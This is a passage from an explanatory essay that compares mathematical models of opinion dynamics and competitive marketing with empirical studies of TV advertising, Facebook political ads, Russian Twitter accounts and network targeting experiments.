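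If opinions were numerical, winning over one friend would always have some lasting effect. Under majority rule, the first part of the budget has no effect unless the second part is spent too, which resembles the message stream with s above 1.

Experiments with numerical opinions also find double counting. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite work by Corazzini and colleagues in which groups of four passed numbers to each other and ended with averages that counted some evidence more than once. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) finds that people guess more accurately with additional observations when those observations don't share a common source. A marketer can benefit from double counting, since four friends who repeat one advertisement may seem to be making four independent recommendations.

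People who average their friends' opinions aren't necessarily naive, though. In *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), rational agents try to track a changing truth, and in equilibrium they behave much as DeGroot's and Friedkin and Johnsen's rules predict. People's reasons for averaging would matter once a marketer started paying one of their friends. Those who average out of habit would keep listening to that friend, whereas those who average for good reasons would presumably listen less if they found out about the payment. Data from before the campaign couldn't distinguish the two groups.

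### Stubbornness and limits to listening

Stubbornness is hard to measure because a stubborn group can look like one whose opinions are still converging. In the three-agent network, two rounds of plain averaging bring opinions to 0.35, 0.23 and 0.17. With a stubbornness of 0.1, they settle at 0.35, 0.21 and 0.19. A single survey would hardly detect the difference, but a campaign's effect lasts under plain averaging and fades when agents are stubborn.

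Friedkin and Johnsen asked members of small discussion groups how much each person, themselves included, had influenced their final opinion. The weight people give themselves serves as a measure of attachment to their first opinion. This avoids repeated surveys, but people may not know what changed their minds, and one discussion can't show whether old opinions return months later. The fading effects in the AI persuasion experiments are consistent with stubbornness, but forgetting would produce the same pattern.

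People may also ignore opinions that are too far from their own. Bounded-confidence models include this behaviour, and the best known is the Hegselmann–Krause model. In each round, every agent adopts the average of all opinions within a fixed distance of its own. *Optimal control of the convergence time in the Hegselmann–Krause dynamics* (Kurz, 2018) adds strategic agents, who can state any opinion in each round and whom the others treat as ordinary members.

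This changes which message works best. Suppose four friends have an opinion of 0.3 and ignore any opinion more than 0.2 from their own, and marketer 1 wants to bring them to 1. If it argues for 1, they ignore it. Its most effective message is 0.5, at the edge of their range, which moves them to (4 × 0.3 + 0.5)/5 = 0.34. It can then argue for 0.54, and so on. The friends move by 0.04 per round, so the marketer can argue for 1 only after 13 rounds. If a rival argues for 0.1 while marketer 1 argues for 0.5, the friends stay at 0.3, and both marketers sound much more moderate than they are.

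A well-placed message can also push people further apart. Suppose six people hold opinions of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, again with a range of 0.2. Without a marketer, they split into two camps at 0.33 and 0.67. If a marketer states an opinion of 0.2 in the first round only, the message pulls the third person away from the fourth, and the camps end up at 0.22 and 0.77.

A rival's most loyal supporters are the easiest to move under the jump rule, but may not move at all under bounded confidence. Kurz's results are mathematical, so they don't show how wide a range of opinions can influence real people. A marketer could estimate this range by sending messages of different strengths to randomly chosen people and checking at what strength the effect disappears.

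### Shared tastes or influence

Friends often agree because they were similar to begin with. Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 0.5. Ann watches a documentary and moves to 0.7, and a week later Ben watches the same documentary and moves to 0.6. An averaging model fits these numbers exactly if Ben gives half his weight to Ann's opinion. But Ann didn't influence Ben, so if a marketer paid to change her opinion, his wouldn't move.

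A model can follow opinions on a platform closely and still be wrong about influence. The close fit of Liu and colleagues' OpinioNet to real social media can't show what would happen if somebody changed one user's opinion. The laboratory games avoid this problem by assigning clues and network positions at random. Posts are also an incomplete record of opinion, because many users read without posting.

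The same difficulty affects studies of messages from outside the network. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) found that strong Republicans had seen about nine times as many posts from Russian accounts as Democrats or independents. A simple comparison would show that people who saw more of these posts were much more likely to vote for Trump, even if the posts persuaded nobody.

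### Television advertising for 288 brands

Firms tend to advertise where and when they expect high sales, which makes their advertising look more effective than it is. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) measured the size of this error using weekly sales of 288 established consumer goods brands in 12,671 US stores between 2010 and 2014.

Before any correction for such targeting, 1% more advertising is associated with 0.030% more sales for the median brand. Once the researchers allow for differences between stores, seasons and months, this figure falls to 0.014%, and the mean across brands falls from 0.042% to 0.023%. These estimates include later sales that result from the same advertising. Comparing counties on either side of television market borders gives almost the same median.

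Doubling advertising would raise the typical brand's sales by about 1%. The estimate is positive and statistically significant for 26% of brands, negative and significant for 7%, and indistinguishable from zero for the rest. Earlier reviews of published studies had reported that a 1% increase in advertising raised sales by more than 0.15% on average, over six times the new mean. Randomised experiments from the 1980s, which the researchers consider the best comparison, found an increase of 0.05% for established products. New products may respond more strongly because fewer people know about them.

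### Political advertising and the Russian accounts

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the last six weeks before the election, Meta, which owns both platforms, removed all political advertisements from the feeds of randomly selected participants. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

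The researchers found no significant effect on any of their nine main outcomes, which included political knowledge, polarisation, turnout and opinions of the candidates, after correcting for the number of tests. The confidence intervals are narrow, and the one for Trump's favourability excludes effects larger than 0.024 standard deviations.

People mostly saw advertisements from their own party, so the experiment also gives an estimate of how much the advertisements helped the party that paid for them. On Facebook, seeing all of them was worth 0.020 net votes per person, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.042. A voter who switches sides counts as two net votes, so the central estimate corresponds to one switch per 100 people. Allcott and colleagues compare this result with earlier experiments:

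| Election | Net votes per 1,000 advertisement views | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2020 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| US state legislature, 2012 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Texas Republican primary, 2014 | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| Berlin state election, 2016 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| US House, Florida, 2018 | −0.38 | 7.96 |
| Mexican municipalities, 2018 | 23.09 | 14.21 |

None of these estimates is significant on its own, but five of the six are positive. Their precision-weighted average is about 0.4 votes per 1,000 views, with an interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. The elections differ greatly and the 2020 result accounts for most of the weight, so this is weak evidence of a small effect.

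Advertising can be worth its cost even if its effect is small. The interval from the 2020 experiment includes effects of up to 30 net votes per $1,000, while an earlier study of television advertising estimated about six. The experiment therefore can't show that the parties wasted their money. It also covers only the end of a polarised campaign, when few voters were still undecided, and only people who agreed to take part.

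The parties' choice of audience doesn't fit the jump rule, under which advertising to people who already agree with the marketer brings the lowest returns. One reason is that 46% of the presidential advertisements asked for donations, while 26% tried to persuade. In the models, marketers' budgets are fixed or come from outside, so a marketer never advertises to its supporters to raise money for its next campaign.

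Eady and colleagues had no random assignment, so they compared how each of 1,496 Twitter users preferred to vote in April 2016 with how they voted in November. Exposure to the Russian accounts was associated with a change of −0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Other events could have affected the most exposed users differently, so the researchers don't call this a causal estimate.

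The paper compares its interval with Trump's lead of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, but the comparison needs two adjustments. Each voter who switches changes the lead by two votes, so if 0.78% of Twitter users switched, the lead among them would change by 1.56 points. But only about 21% of US adults used Twitter. If Wisconsin was typical and the effect stayed on Twitter, the lead among all voters would have changed by about 0.33 points, too little to reverse the result. The study does not cover other parts of the Russian operation, such as hacking.

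### The effects in the models' units

The jump rule makes it possible to compare these effects with the numerical examples. For an agent who starts at 0.5, they correspond to the following amounts of advertising:

| | Shift in opinion, percentage points | Units of advertising |
|---|---|---|
| One unit under the jump rule | 25 | 1 |
| A conversation with a persuasive language model | 13 | 0.35 |
| Six weeks of political advertisements on Facebook | 1.0 (−0.1 to 2.1) | 0.02 |
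| Russian accounts on Twitter | −0.2 (−1.2 to 0.8) | None detected |

The Facebook figure depends on the agent's starting opinion. An agent who favours the advertiser at 0.9 can move only slightly further towards it, so a shift of one point would take 0.11 units. From either starting point, six weeks of advertising had far less weight than the agent's existing opinion, whereas in most of the examples a single campaign has about as much weight as that opinion, or more.

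The result for television is similar. The agent with an influence power of 3 rests at 1/3 when the marketers buy 1/3 and 2/3 of a unit. If marketer 1 bought 1% more, its sales would rise by 0.33% in that campaign, 14 times the mean that Shapiro and colleagues measured. To match that mean, the two marketers together would have to buy only about 0.036 units per campaign. Opinion would then take about 20 campaigns to move halfway to its resting point, instead of reaching it in one.

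The marketers in this example also spend 33% and 17% of their revenue on advertising, while the median brand spends 2.8% of its revenue on television advertising. The models don't fix the length of a campaign, so a longer one could contain more advertising. But the examples show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

### When neighbours pass effects on

If people simply average their opinions as they talk, an advertising effect too small to detect in one person doesn't grow. Averaging only preserves a rise that all agents share. The total effect grows only if the advertising reaches people with more influence than average, or if people follow a different rule, such as the majority rule with its tipping points.

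Conversation can also spread the messages themselves. By election day, 75–80% of the Twitter users' exposure to foreign influence accounts, most of them Russian, came from retweets, mainly by ordinary accounts they followed. Such sharing gives an operator more views for its money but doesn't make each view more persuasive.

Experiments on individuals can miss effects that pass between people, because a participant who sees no political advertisements still talks to friends who do. Suppose everyone listens equally to everyone else, and advertising adds d to the opinion to which each person is stubbornly attached. People who see the advertisements end up with opinions d higher than they would have been without any advertising. A single person who doesn't see them still ends up with an opinion (1 − s)d higher, where s is stubbornness. The experiment therefore measures only the difference between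 them, sd, instead of the full effect, d.

The upper limit of 2.1 points in the Facebook experiment would allow for a true effect of 4.2 points if s were 0.5, or 21 points if s were 0.1. With no stubbornness and enough conversation, the experiment would show no effect, however powerful the advertising. These are extreme cases, since real people don't listen equally to everyone and many of their friends see the other party's advertisements.

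Comparing whole places largely avoids this problem. The television study compared markets, so its sales figures include purchases by people who heard about a brand from neighbours, yet it still found small effects. Large hidden effects of conversation are therefore unlikely for established consumer goods. The evidence on elections is less clear. The Berlin study compared postal districts and found more votes per view than the 2020 experiment on individuals, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

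### Whether central people are the best targets

In 2015, David Kim and colleagues reported a trial, with no competing marketer, in 32 Honduran villages. More people took up vitamins when the programme began with friends named by randomly chosen villagers than when it began with random villagers. Network position can therefore matter in practice. But starting with the most connected villagers gave no such advantage, so counting links, the simplest way to find influential people, didn't identify the best targets.

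*Competing for Influence in Networks through Strategic Targeting* (Comola, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2024) tested competition in the laboratory. Participants played against a computer in networks of five automated nodes that followed DeGroot's rule. After seeing the computer's choice, a participant linked to one node to try to pull the average opinion towards 1, while the computer pulled it towards 0. The computer's influence varied from period to period.

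In a star-shaped network, the better response to an opponent who has chosen the centre depends on the opponent's relative influence. With equal influence, a participant gets an average opinion of 0.50 by also choosing the centre and 0.40 by choosing an outer node. If the opponent has nine times the participant's influence, the centre yields only 0.10 and an outer node 0.15, because the outer node is influenced only by the centre and the participant.

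Participants chose a best response about 70% of the time, and more often in later parts of the experiment. When they made mistakes, they tended to choose central nodes and avoid the opponent's target. They also preferred nodes that already leaned their way, although initial opinions had no effect on the outcome. Comola and colleagues report in the version published in 2026 that these mistakes caused significant losses.

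The experiment supports the assumption that marketers respond sensibly to rivals, at least when the network is small and the rival's move is visible. It can't show whether targeting central people is worthwhile in real advertising, because the nodes followed the averaging rule by design. It also doesn't test an equilibrium, because the opponent never responded to the participant.

### Whether rivals overspend

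The television study did find overspending. If manufacturers keep 30% of the retail price as their margin, the returns are:

| | Median return | Brands with a positive return |
|---|---|---|
| One week's advertising, compared with none that week | −88% | 12% |
| All advertising, compared with none at all | −57% | 34% |

The median brand spends 2.8% of its revenue on television advertising, so 1% more advertising costs 0.028% of revenue. This raises sales by 0.014%, which at a 30% margin earns 0.0042% of revenue, so the brand loses about 85% of the additional spending. Estimates for the whole advertising schedule are less certain, and for 58% of brands the interval includes both profits and losses.

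Shapiro and colleagues find that most brands could have earned more by cutting their advertising while their competitors' advertising stayed the same. This differs from the overspending that the models of competition predict, where no firm could gain by cutting its spending alone. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may fear for their careers if their advertising proves unprofitable, or may overestimate its effect.

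The finding therefore counts against the assumption that firms choose their budgets well, but it doesn't show whether rivals would gain by cutting back together. To test that, researchers would have to reduce all competitors' advertising at once and measure the effect on profits. The Facebook experiment removed both parties' advertisements, but only from the feeds of a tiny share of voters, so it couldn't show how the parties would respond to a general reduction.

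None of these studies tests the jump rule's prediction that people who hear from both marketers end up at the cost-ratio share, whatever their initial opinions. A legal limit on campaign spending that applied only in some districts could be used to test part of the theory. If the limit cut both sides' spending by the same proportion where opinions had already settled, the jump rule predicts that vote shares would stay the same.
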